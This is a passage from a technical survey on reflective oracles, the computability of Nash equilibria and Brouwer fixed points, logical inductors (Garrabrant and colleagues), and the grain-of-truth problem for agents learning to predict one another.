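Let sᵢ be the probability that O answers 1 to (Eᵢ, 1/2), which is also the probability that agent i takes action 1. Reflectivity on that query means sᵢ = 1 if action 1 gives agent i the higher expected utility against the others' probabilities, sᵢ = 0 if action 0 does, and sᵢ can be any probability if they tie. Those are exactly the conditions for sᵢ to be a best reply. So O is reflective on all n queries if and only if (s₁, …, sₙ) is a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are the agents' expected utilities.

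In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, a win have utility 1 and a loss 0. The first player, who wants the coins to match, expects s₂ from heads and 1 − s₂ from tails, so E₁ outputs 1 with probability (s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1)/2 = s₂. For the second player, the same calculation gives 1 − s₁. If O answered 1 to the second player's query 60% of the time, it would have to answer 1 to the first player every time, and therefore 0 to the second player every time, which contradicts the 60%. Only the equilibrium found earlier, s₁ = s₂ = 1/2, is consistent.

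The oracle's probabilities need not be 1/2. Suppose the first player earns only 0.5 for a match on tails. Heads is now worth s₂ to the first player and tails 0.5(1 − s₂), and these are equal when s₂ = 1/3. The second player's payoffs have not changed, so s₁ is still 1/2. O must now answer the second player's query with 1 a third of the time, although 1/3 appears in neither player's program.

These results depend on O using fresh randomness for every answer. If O instead flipped its coin once per query and repeated the result whenever that query was sent again, a machine could send the first player's query (E₁, 1/2), play the opposite, and win every time. The first player would then do better to change its play. With fresh coins the same machine wins half the time, because it learns the first player's probabilities but not its actual move.

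Every equilibrium also has an oracle that produces it. Given an equilibrium, let O answer each query (Eᵢ, 1/2) with the probability the equilibrium requires, and use the stronger existence theorem to make O reflective on all other queries while keeping these answers. The machines Eᵢ query the oracle only about one another, so its other answers do not affect them. If a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle therefore determines which one the agents play. In a game where two players both win if they choose the same side of a coin, one oracle makes both play heads, another makes both play tails, and a third makes both play at random.

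The agents in these results follow causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes. In W(a) only the agent's own choice changes, while the other agents act as they would anyway, even if one of them is an exact copy. Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma therefore both defect, because each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain if they cooperated. The defection comes from the choice of W(a), and the oracle does not require it. *Forum Digest* reports an attempt to build agents that treat their decision as settling what similar agents do, but judges the result unsatisfactory because those agents take only exact copies into account.

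### What the oracle assumes about the world

Classical game theory starts from a list of players, each with a set of strategies. The construction by Fallenstein and colleagues doesn't need this list. An agent has a program for the world and a way to vary its own action in that program. Other agents may appear anywhere in the program, in the same code as rocks and clouds, and the agent doesn't need to know which parts are agents. Nash equilibrium then follows from each agent maximising its own utility. The theory doesn't have to assume that players randomise at the right rates, because the oracle's answers provide the randomness at those rates.

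The construction also avoids the regress of ever stronger oracles that began with the halting oracle. According to Kusum, the same regress affects prediction when the oracle never randomises, because the best predictor for hypotheses that use the oracle is computable only with a stronger oracle. With a reflective oracle, such a predictor belongs to the class of hypotheses it predicts.

An agent's hypotheses must all be machines that use the agent's own oracle, and Fallenstein and colleagues assume that such a machine can also compute the laws of physics. They suggest picturing a cellular automaton, a grid of cells updated by fixed rules, whose rules refer to the oracle. The parts of the world outside the agent can run on ordinary computation and still satisfy this assumption. But the agent's program consists of a query to the oracle, so a world that contains the agent also contains the oracle.

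*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* calls the assumption that all players share one oracle critical and hard to justify. If one player's oracle settles on heads in the matching game and the other's settles on tails, both players act optimally on a false prediction. The paper finds a shared oracle more reasonable for a single agent that predicts both itself and its surroundings, and possibly for members of a common culture or for subagents within one mind. For similar reasons, the assumption might be reasonable for two copies of an AI system that run the same approximation to an oracle, though they would need independent random numbers.

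*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends reflective oracles as a way to place AIXI inside its own environment. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which plans over all computable environments with unlimited computing power. The reflective version still has unlimited computing power, and the paper describes this as a serious limitation. It is therefore unclear what the model implies about an agent that rewrites itself to think faster.

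## What it takes to compute a fixed point

No program can replace a reflective oracle, even approximately. Suppose a program could compute, to within 1/3, the probability that a reflective oracle O answers 1 to any given query. Then define a machine N:

1. Obtain N's own code.
2. Use the program to compute, to within 1/3, the probability that O answers 1 to the query (N, 1/2).
3. Output 0 if the result is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

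N always halts and uses no randomness, so it outputs 1 with probability either 0 or 1. If N outputs 1, O must always answer 1, so the computed number is at least 2/3 and N outputs 0. If N outputs 0, O must always answer 0, so the computed number is at most 1/3 and N outputs 1. Both cases are contradictory. The machine that returns the opposite of O's answer caused no contradiction because it received only a single random answer, while N uses an estimate of the probability that O answers 1.

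Leike and colleagues use this argument to show that a reflective oracle need not solve the halting problem, and remark that a similar one proves non-computability. Their proof takes a limit-computable reflective oracle O, which the next subsection constructs. Suppose a machine H with access to O, given any program, outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 if the program halts and below 1/2 if it doesn't. Querying O on whether H outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 would then settle every halting question with certainty. A machine with access to O could therefore compute O's own probabilities to any chosen precision. To get within 1/6 of a probability, it would go through the sequence of guesses that converges to it, checking for each guess whether a search for a later guess more than 1/6 away would ever halt. The first guess for which the search would never halt is within 1/6 of the limit. The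 machine could then do what N does, which leads to the same contradiction.

So a halting oracle is enough to compute this reflective oracle, but this reflective oracle is not enough to decide halting.

### Building an oracle in the limit

Leike and colleagues number all the queries q₁, q₂, q₃, … and approximate the oracle on longer and longer initial parts of the list. A k-partial oracle assigns each of the first k queries a probability that the answer is 1, and this probability must be a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ.

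The test of a k-partial oracle runs the machines in the first k queries for at most k steps each. If a machine sends one of these k queries, and the query has value v, the machine gets the answer 1 with probability v − w and the answer 0 with probability 1 − v − w (a negative number counts as 0). With the remaining probability, or if the machine sends a later query, the run stops without output. Because runs can stop this way, the probability of each output is a lower bound on its probability with any full oracle whose values lie within w of the partial one.

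A k-partial oracle passes the test if, for each of the first k queries (M, p), its value is 1 whenever the lower bound on the probability that M outputs 1 exceeds p, and 0 whenever the lower bound on the probability that M outputs 0 exceeds 1 − p. The test always finishes because it sums over only finitely many patterns of coin flips and answers.

A (k+1)-partial oracle extends a k-partial one if it changes none of the first k values by more than w/2. The search then works like this:

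1. Start with a 1-partial oracle that passes the test. There are only three candidates, with the values 0, 1/2 and 1.
2. Move from the current k-partial oracle to an extension that passes the test at level k + 1.
3. If no untried extension passes, go back one level and try another one there.

The search can always extend at least one branch. Rounding any reflective oracle's probabilities for the first k queries to the nearest multiples of w gives a partial oracle that passes every test, and as k grows, each of these extends the one before. This step uses the theorem that reflective oracles exist, so although Leike and colleagues call their proof constructive, it still depends on the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem.

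Each level has finitely many partial oracles, so the search can abandon its choice there only finitely often, and it eventually settles at level 1, then at level 2, and so on. Along the final path, the values of each query converge because the changes after level k add up to at most w. The limit is a reflective oracle because the lower bounds rise towards the true output probabilities. If M outputs 1 with probability above p, some lower bound exceeds p, and from then on the test requires the value 1.

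The earlier machine M returns the opposite of O's answer to (M, 1/2). Let v be the value of that query. Once k is large enough for M to finish, the run outputs 1 with probability 1 − v − w. If v is below 1/2 − w, this probability exceeds 1/2, so the test requires v = 1, a contradiction. Values above 1/2 + w are ruled out in the same way, so only 1/2 and its two neighbours on the grid remain.

But suppose that M takes 1,000 steps to finish and that (M, 1/2) is the fifth query on the list. Up to level 999, the runs of M stop without output, so the value 0 passes every test. It fails at level 1,000. The extensions can't have moved it by more than 1/32, so the search has to return to level 5 and choose again, but only after trying every combination of the other values that passed the tests on the way. Level 10 alone has about 10³⁰ partial oracles.

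The search never confirms that an answer is final. If the current branch survives, the value at level k is within w of the final one, but the search can rule out a branch only by exhausting it and can never confirm that a branch will survive. No program can compute how long to wait before the first k levels are final, because combining it with the search would compute a reflective oracle to any chosen precision, which the machine N rules out.

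*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* refines the algorithm by subtracting w from the answer probabilities. The 2016 version subtracted only w/2, which allows the lower bounds to fall from one level to the next. The new version also handles machines with any finite number of possible outputs, using additional tests that ensure each output has a single cutoff. For example, if the partial oracle denies that any of three outputs has a probability above 0.3, the cutoffs add up to at most 0.9, which is less than 1, so the partial oracle fails. According to the paper, some reflective oracles are not limit computable, because the cutoff of a looping machine can be any number and most numbers are not limit computable.

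If the oracle O is limit computable, so is anything an agent computes with it. Kusum describes a predictor whose forecasts a program with access to O can compute to any chosen precision. If O is limit computable, the forecasts are limit computable without access to O. Leike and colleagues show that in any computable environment with several agents, there are limit-computable policies that are optimal against one another, even after sequences of events that never happen.

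### Finite sets of queries

The problem becomes computable when only finitely many queries matter, because it can then be solved through a game. Fallenstein and colleagues build this game from n queries that refer only to one another and whose machines send at most B queries per run. Every Nash equilibrium of the game gives an oracle that is reflective on those n queries.

Let K be a machine that sends O the query (K, 1/2) twice and outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and 1 otherwise. If O answers 1 with probability x, K outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². Neither x = 0 nor x = 1 is consistent, so O must randomize, which it can do only if 1 − x² is exactly 1/2. Therefore x is 1/√2, or about 0.707.

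In the game for K, a main player chooses 1 with probability x. The payoff for choosing 0 is 1/2, the threshold in the query, and the expected payoff for choosing 1 must be 1 − x². Payoffs can depend only on the players' actual choices, and one choice by the main player can't represent two independent answers, so the game has two copy players. The main player's payoff for choosing 1 is 0 if both copies choose 1, and 1 otherwise.

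An auxiliary player keeps each copy accurate. The copy earns 1 for making the same choice as its auxiliary player, which earns 1 when its choice matches the main player's and the copy's does not. Let x and y be the probabilities that the main player and the copy choose 1. The auxiliary player's expected payoff is y(1 − x) from choosing 0 and (1 − y)x from choosing 1. If y were above x, the auxiliary player would always choose 0, and so would the copy, making y = 0, which cannot be above x. If y were below x, both would always choose 1, making y = 1, which cannot be below x. So y = x at every equilibrium.

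The general construction has n(2B + 1) players with two strategies each, so K needs five players. If the machines have a limit on their running time, the payoffs are fractions, and a program can compute the oracle's probabilities to any chosen precision. Such a program doesn't help N predict itself, because writing down the payoffs for a query about N requires running N, and N would begin by writing down the same payoffs.

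### How long finite games take to solve

1/√2 is irrational, so a program that returns rational numbers can only approximate it. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) notes that some games with three or more players have only irrational equilibria, even when every payoff is rational. An approximate equilibrium with error ε is a list of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone.

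This error affects how often an oracle can answer wrongly. Suppose the copies in the constructed game match exactly, and a machine's true probability of outputting 1 is 0.2 below the threshold. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the main player loses 0.2x compared with always choosing 0. With ε = 0.01, this loss can be at most 0.01, so the oracle answers wrongly at most 5% of the time. If the machine's probability is within 0.01 of the threshold, the same ε allows any answer.

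Finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete when the allowed error ε must shrink in inverse proportion to a power of the game's size. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In its defining problem, a small program describes an enormous network of paths by computing the nodes before and after any given node. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. One always exists, but following the path to it may take exponentially many steps. PPAD-complete problems are as hard as any in the class, and no one knows an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

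Finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is also PPAD-complete. With three players, the exact problem is complete for FIXP, the class of problems that involve finding exact fixed points of continuous maps built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, minimum and maximum. *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) describes a version called FIXPₐ, where the task is to find a list of fractions within a given distance of an exact solution. A verifier that needs to know how close a candidate is to a true equilibrium has to solve this version, because players may gain little by deviating from a point that is still far from any equilibrium.

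Results published in 2026 are mostly negative. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers games with payoffs from 0 to 1, where an error of ε = 1 guarantees nothing. Polynomial-time algorithms reach an error of about 0.31 for two players and 1/2 for three, but the best known error approaches 1 as the number of players grows. The paper shows that this is probably unavoidable. For every fixed ε below 1, there is a number of players for which reaching error ε takes more than polynomial time, roughly Nˡᵒᵍᴺ steps for a payoff table of size N. The result assumes PPAD-ETH, the hypothesis that the path problem takes nearly exponential time.

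Preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude report refutations of a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, using algorithms that solve the logic problem 3-SAT faster than it allows. Deng and colleagues explain that the reported speedups are too small to contradict PPAD-ETH, whose original formulation already leaves room for them. They also cite an OpenAI preprint that reports a proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. This conjecture implies that the problem stays hard for some games even if a fixed share of the players are allowed to gain more than ε.

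Computing a fixed point can remain hard even when a fairly large error is allowed. A generalized circuit is a network of simple arithmetic operations whose outputs may feed back into earlier ones. A solution gives every wire a value from 0 to 1 such that each operation is correct to within ε. According to *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026), finding a solution is PPAD-complete for every fixed ε below 1/6 and takes polynomial time from 1/6 upwards. Such a circuit is close to a self-model with many interdependent parts, so allowing an error of 0.15 in every part doesn't make the self-model easy to compute.

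Finding an equilibrium is no easier in general for crowds. Liu (2026), in *The Complexity of Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, studies games where only the number of people making each choice matters, as with the commuters choosing a bridge. Approximating an equilibrium very accurately is PPAD-complete with two choices, and finding one exactly is FIXP-complete with three.

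These results concern the worst case, and a particular game may be much easier to solve. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* mentions first-price auctions where bidders stay within a budget by sitting out some auctions at random. Their equilibrium is unique and may involve irrational numbers, but a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it. Checking a proposed approximate equilibrium against a full payoff table is easy, so a verifier could leave the search to someone else.

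### Continuous maps with no computable fixed point

Every map in FIXP has a fixed point whose coordinates solve polynomial equations, so a program can compute that point to any chosen precision. A response map can be computable in a broader sense, meaning that a program can compute its output to any chosen precision when given a precise enough input.

For a single probability, such a map f still has a computable fixed point. If f(r) = r for some fraction r, then r is the fixed point. If not, a program can determine for every fraction whether f lies above or below the diagonal, and repeated halving works. The trouble is knowing which case applies. Let f be the map whose graph connects these points by straight lines, for some small number δ:

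f(0) = 1/3, f(1/3) = 1/3 + δ, f(2/3) = 2/3 + δ, f(1) = 2/3.

If δ is slightly positive, the only fixed point is just above 2/3. If δ is slightly negative, it is just below 1/3. If δ is 0, every number from 1/3 to 2/3 is a fixed point. A program that has to return a fixed point to within 0.1 must choose its answer after reading δ to some finite precision. If δ is 0, that reading is also consistent with small positive and small negative values, and no answer is within 0.1 of the fixed point for both. So no single program can find a fixed point for every computable map on the interval, even though each of these maps has a computable fixed point.

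With two or more probabilities, even that weaker guarantee fails. In 1963 the Soviet logician V. P. Orevkov constructed a computable map of the square to itself, defined only at points with computable coordinates, that moves every such point. In 1985 Günter Baigger constructed a computable continuous map of the whole square that does the same. Baigger's map has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, but no program can compute both of that point's coordinates to arbitrary precision. The argument for one dimension fails here because a connected set of fixed points on a line is either a single point or an interval that contains fractions, while a connected set in the plane can avoid every computable point.

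Vasco Brattka, Stéphane Le Roux, Joseph Miller and Arno Pauly later proved in *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (2019) that, from two dimensions upwards, finding a Brouwer fixed point is exactly as hard as finding an infinite path through an infinite tree whose nodes each have at most two branches. A program can describe such a tree completely even when no program can follow an infinite path through it. The paper also proves that limiting how much the map can stretch distances doesn't make the problem easier, unless the limit is a factor of 1 or less.

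The search for a reflective oracle is of this kind, and a similar search finds a fixed point of any computable map from the square to itself in the limit. This second search divides the square into smaller and smaller pieces, discards a piece once a calculation shows that the map moves every point in it, and always continues in the first remaining piece. It eventually discards every piece without a fixed point and never discards a piece that contains one.

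The same method applies to the self-describing probabilities of 2013. If an assignment is incoherent, gives some theorem a probability below 1, or violates the one-way principle, finitely many of its values, known precisely enough, are enough to detect the fault. A search that discards faulty assignments therefore approaches one that satisfies all the conditions, and a formula of arithmetic can define that assignment. This answers the 2013 objection that the existence proof left the probabilities undefined, although the search doesn't show when a value has settled.

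The table compares these cases with contractions, the maps that shrink distances by a fixed factor c below 1.

| Construction | Is a solution computable? | What a stopped computation guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Self-describing probabilities certain of Peano arithmetic | Never computable; some are limit computable | No bound on the error for a given sentence |
| Reflective oracle for all queries | Never computable; some are limit computable, others are not | At level k, an error of at most 2⁻ᵏ if the current branch survives, and otherwise nothing |
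| Finite game with fractions as payoffs, including the games built from finite sets of queries | Exactly for two players; to any chosen precision for more | A limit on what any player can gain by deviating; a limit on the distance from an equilibrium requires solving the harder problem FIXPₐ |
| Computable continuous map on the interval from 0 to 1 | Some fixed point is, to any chosen precision, but no one program works for all maps | When halving works, an interval that contains a fixed point |
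| Computable continuous map in two or more dimensions | Not for every map; some fixed point is always limit computable | A limit on the residual, but not on the distance from a fixed point |
| Computable contraction with a known factor c | The only fixed point is, to any chosen precision | A distance of at most the residual divided by 1 − c |

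## Logical inductors: computable beliefs that become consistent in the limit

Limit computability alone is a weak requirement. A program could give every sentence probability 0, search through all proofs, and raise a sentence's probability to 1 once it finds a proof. This program is eventually right about every theorem, but it gives each one probability 0 until it finds the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues looked for a program whose probabilities are reasonable long before it finds a proof, including those for statements about itself. They treat probabilities as prices in a market and require that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited money at limited risk. They call a market that meets this requirement a logical inductor.

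### Prices, traders and the criterion

The market runs in days, and its definition has four parts:

- On day n, each sentence φ has a price Pₙ(φ), a fraction from 0 to 1. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 40 cents corresponds to a probability of 40%.
- A deductive process is a program that publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
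- A plausible world on day n is an assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence published so far true.
- A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day, in an amount of time that grows at most polynomially with n. The strategy consists of formulas for how many shares of certain sentences to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including today's. The formulas can use addition, multiplication, maximum and a form of division that never divides by zero, so the amounts vary continuously with the prices.

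A trader exploits the market if its net worth, calculated on every day and in every plausible world, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no trader exploits the market.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader's possible losses grow until the deductive process publishes the sentence. From then on, every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so this market fails the criterion.

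The criterion also constrains the prices of sentences that nobody can ever prove or refute. Suppose the process publishes "φ or ψ", although neither φ nor ψ is provable, and φ is priced at 20 cents and ψ at 30. Ten shares of each cost five dollars and are worth at least ten dollars in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this way of valuing shares with a market that pays only when someone finds a proof, whose prices would be probabilities of provability. Using plausible worlds allows even a provably unprovable sentence to have a positive price, and makes the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to 1.

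Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of a logical inductor converge, because a trader could otherwise keep buying a share when its price is low and selling it when its price is high. The limiting prices P∞ are coherent. Prices can also approach 1 before proofs are found. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. One can quickly write down the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" for every n, so its price on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if running the program on input n takes far longer than n days.

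### The daily fixed point

Each day's trades depend on that day's prices, and the prices have to take the trades into account. The algorithm handles this circularity as follows:

1. List all traders, and on day n consider only the first n.
2. For each trader and each whole number b, make a copy that scales down its trades so that it can never lose more than b dollars in any plausible world.
3. Add up all the copies, giving the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Together they can lose at most two dollars.
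4. Choose prices at which this combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars today, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The combined trader's gains over all days add up to less than one dollar, so it doesn't exploit the market. If any single trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted copies would too. That copy's unlimited gains, multiplied by its fixed weight, would outweigh the losses of all the others, so the combined trader would also exploit the market. Therefore, no trader exploits the market.

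Step 4 needs a fixed point. The traders trade only finitely many sentences on a given day, so the possible prices form a cube. Let p be a list of prices and T(p) the list of shares that the combined trader buys at those prices, with negative numbers for sales. The map sends p to p + T(p), then replaces entries below 0 with 0 and entries above 1 with 1. It is continuous because T is, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. At the fixed point, the combined trader buys a sentence only if its price is already 1 and sells only if its price is already 0, so neither trade can make a profit.

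For example, if there is one sentence φ and the combined trader buys 2(0.7 − p) shares at price p, the map sends p to 1.4 − p, cut off at 1. Its only fixed point is 0.7, where the trader does nothing. In general the fixed point may be irrational, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions for one that is close enough. On day 5, this means that the combined trader can gain at most 1/32 of a dollar. A search that tries 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3 in that order stops at 2/3, where the trader buys 1/15 of a share and gains 1/45 of a dollar if φ is true. The search always ends, because fractions close enough to the fixed point pass the test, and each test checks only finitely many combinations of truth values.

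The fixed point here is a set of prices that the traders' orders leave unchanged, whereas in the turnout forecast it was a prediction that came true. Step 4 limits the traders' gain for every combination of truth values, including impossible ones, so the argument still works when the truth of a sentence depends on its price.

### "My price on day n is below 0.3"

For each n, let Gₙ be a sentence with

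Gₙ ⇔ Pₙ(Gₙ) < 0.3.

Each day n has its own sentence Gₙ, rather than one sentence G that keeps the same meaning while its price changes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(Gₙ) converges to 0.3 as n grows. If the price were at most 0.3 − ε on infinitely many days, for some fixed ε > 0, then Gₙ would be true on all of those days, and a trader could repeatedly buy at under 30 cents and eventually collect a dollar each time. If the price were at least 0.3 + ε on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling.

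The price of one of these sentences, say G₁₀₀₀, changes over time roughly like this:

| Time | Price of G₁₀₀₀ |
|---|---|
| The first days | Anything, and 0 if no trader has dealt in it yet |
| Later, but before day 1000 | Near 0.3, if the market has already learned how these sentences work |
| Day 1000 | Very close to 0.3, for example 0.2999 or 0.3001 |
| Long after day 1000 | Approaching 1 if the price on day 1000 was below 0.3, and 0 otherwise |

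The last change is not a paradox, because G₁₀₀₀ is about the price on one particular day, and the deductive process can eventually compute that price by running the algorithm.

The traders determine which side of 0.3 the price falls on, and any trade that moves the price across that threshold loses money. Suppose the only trader buys n(0.3 − p) shares of Gₙ. The price is then exactly 0.3 every day, and every Gₙ is false. A second trader could try to profit by selling a tenth of a share each day. The new fixed point is 0.3 − 0.1/n, which on day 100 is 0.299. But now G₁₀₀ is true, and the second trader owes 10 cents on a sale that brought in about 3. If it buys a tenth of a share instead, it pushes the price above 0.3, which makes the sentence false and the share worthless.

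In the full market, the share of true sentences among G₁, …, Gₙ comes arbitrarily close to 0.3 again and again, and no efficient trader can find a lasting bias in the price. But the algorithm is deterministic, so a program with enough time to run it can compute in advance which side of 0.3 the price will be on.

This depends on the traders being continuous. Suppose a trader could buy one share of Gₙ whenever the price is below 0.3 and sell one otherwise. Like the contrarian agent's response map, the price map would jump at the threshold and have no fixed point. The trader would also make at least 30 cents a day at any price, so no market could meet the criterion. Because of continuity, each day's strategy can read prices only with limited precision. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that traders could instead submit a set of acceptable trades at each price, as in Kakutani's theorem, or see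 only random truth values drawn according to the prices, much as a machine receives a reflective oracle's answers.

### Introspection and trust in later beliefs

The introspection theorem is about sequences of sentences φₙ that a program can write down efficiently, with bounds aₙ and bₙ that may depend on past and present prices. Choose margins δₙ that shrink to 0 and that a program can compute efficiently. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that for every n:

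- If Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the sentence "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" has a price above 1 − εₙ on day n.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the range from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, that sentence has a price below εₙ on day n.

This is the two-way reflection principle, with margins. The theorem doesn't cover prices right at the threshold, where the exact version failed. The proof uses a trader that buys the sentence "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" only when the price of φₙ is inside the range. Every such purchase eventually pays a dollar, so the sentence's price can't stay low.

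A logical inductor also has a form of trust in its later prices. Let f(n) be a day after day n. Today's price of φₙ approaches today's expectation of its price on day f(n), so the inductor does not expect its later self to move the price in any particular direction. The self-trust theorem goes further. Let w be 0 if the later price is at most p, 1 if it is at least p + δ, and in between let it rise in a straight line. Write Eₙ for the expectation on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if true and 0 if false. Then

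Eₙ(φₙ · w) ≥ p · Eₙ(w) − an error that shrinks to 0.

Dividing by Eₙ(w) shows that, conditional on φₙ later having a price above 0.95, the inductor's probability for φₙ today is at least about 0.95. The division is valid only when Eₙ(w) does not shrink to 0, since a tiny error divided by a tiny number can be large.

The gradual weight w is necessary. Let φₙ be the sentence "the inductor's price for φₙ on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, φₙ is certainly false, so the inductor would be wrong to trust that price. But conditional only on the later price being extremely close to 0.5, the inductor's probability for φₙ today is about 0.5.

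A logical inductor avoids part of the limit set by Löb's theorem by learning instead of proving. For every computable function f, the day-n price of "Peano arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. The price of the general claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent does not approach 1, because P∞ gives a value strictly between 0 and 1 to every sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

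### What the algorithm costs

The daily search is extremely slow. If traders deal in only 20 sentences and prices move in steps of one cent, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible lists of prices, and the search has to check about a million combinations of truth values for each list. The real algorithm also combines a growing number of traders, each with many budgets. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time abysmal and do not intend it for practical use.

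Waiting longer does not solve the problem, because no program can compute how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for any theorem and any ε, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. Running two searches side by side would then decide whether any given sentence is provable. One search looks for a proof. The other tries smaller and smaller values of ε, looking for a day after the computed one on which the price is at most 1 − ε. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability, so no such bound is computable.

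The criterion also does not constrain the prices on any particular day. A logical inductor remains one even if its prices for the first billion days are replaced with arbitrary ones, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a billion days. A verifier that reads a price on day n therefore cannot use the criterion to tell how far off that price is.

### Faster and finite-time versions

Garrabrant and colleagues note that replacing the polynomial-time traders with linear-time ones in the same construction would give a faster inductor that learns fewer patterns. They also suggest choosing a narrow subject and a collection of very simple traders, then finding roughly stable prices by gradient descent, which makes repeated small corrections. They left it as an empirical question whether this would work well.

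Forecasters can obtain finite-time guarantees when they learn the outcomes promptly. The idea behind step 4 is older than logical induction. In the 2006 protocol of *Predictions as statements and decisions*, a sceptic announces a strategy for betting against the forecast before the forecaster makes it, and the forecaster can always choose a forecast that keeps the sceptic's capital from growing, whatever happens. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), a tutorial on this family of methods, presents forecasting as a way to correct past mistakes. Perdomo's forecaster also has an explicit error rate, but it sees an outcome after every forecast, whereas a logical inductor may wait any length of time for a proof. The argument against computable bounds concerns all theorems at once, so it does not exclude a bound for a limited class of sentences, each of which the deductive process settles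 by a known day.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. Its agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis about rewards infinitely often and follows the ones whose predicted rewards are borne out. The agent needn't know all logical truths, but testing hypotheses infinitely often again sets no deadline.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses the 2016 definition of a logical inductor to describe how a program could form graded expectations about another program before any proof is available. The survey also poses an open problem about the proof-based counterpart. Consider a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other program will cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length implies that two copies of this program cooperate once k is large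 enough. Levine asks how large k must be, and explains that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would give a sufficient proof length, whereas the theorem shows only that one exists.

### Compared with the 2013 probability predicate

A logical inductor needs neither the new symbol for P nor the reflection axioms of the 2013 construction. Pₙ is the output of a program that arithmetic can describe, and anyone with enough time can compute it exactly. The inductor therefore learns to assign high probability to true statements about its current probabilities and low probability to false ones, up to the margins.

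A logical inductor can also take on new assumptions more easily. The 2013 function cannot condition on the statement that it is coherent and satisfies reflection, because it gives that statement probability 0. A logical inductor gives every sentence that its theory does not refute a positive price in the limit. Conditioning on such a sentence produces another logical inductor, for the theory with that sentence added.

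The 2013 function is coherent and satisfies its one-way principle for every sentence, whereas a logical inductor has these properties only approximately, and only after an unknown number of days. The theorems about a logical inductor's beliefs about itself also cover only its prices on particular days. The proof for Gₙ relies on the deductive process eventually settling Gₙ, but that process may never settle a claim about the limiting prices. So the theorem does not determine the price of a sentence G that is equivalent to P∞(G) < 0.3, although the 2013 construction assigns its own version exactly 0.3.

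Neither construction satisfies the Gaifman condition. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable process can have limiting beliefs that are coherent and also satisfy this condition. Their inductor can therefore become confident that each particular computation will fail to find a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, yet still assign some probability to the claim that a contradiction exists.

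An agent that chooses between actions using these prices still faces the difficulty in Drescher's example. If the agent is a deterministic program, the deductive process eventually refutes "the agent takes A" for every action A that it doesn't take. The price of that sentence goes to 0, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that probabilities conditional on it are reasonable.

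## Agents that learn to predict themselves

The agents in the reflective-oracle games know one another's programs from the start. Most agents have to learn what others will do by watching them, while the others do the same. Under some conditions their predictions become consistent with one another, but researchers took 22 years to find a large class of agents that meets those conditions.

### The grain of truth problem

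A Bayesian learner gives a positive probability to each hypothesis on a list, then shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predict its observations best. If the true process is on the list, the learner's predictions converge to the truth. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied this to players who repeat a game forever. If each player gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use, and plays a best reply to its beliefs, their play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium.

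The condition is hard to meet because the other players are learners too. Each player's list must be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best replies to beliefs about the strategies on it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing strategies one at a time does not work. Adding player 1's strategy to player 2's list changes player 2's beliefs. Player 2's best reply may then change too, and the new one may be missing from player 1's list.

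Leike and colleagues describe a small list of this kind for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Strategy gₜ cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who believes the opponent uses one of these strategies will cooperate until the risk of a defection becomes too high and then defect for good. This plan is one of the gₜ, whatever the player's prior. But if we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, resuming cooperation after a defection can give a higher payoff. No gₜ does this, so the best reply is no longer always on the list.

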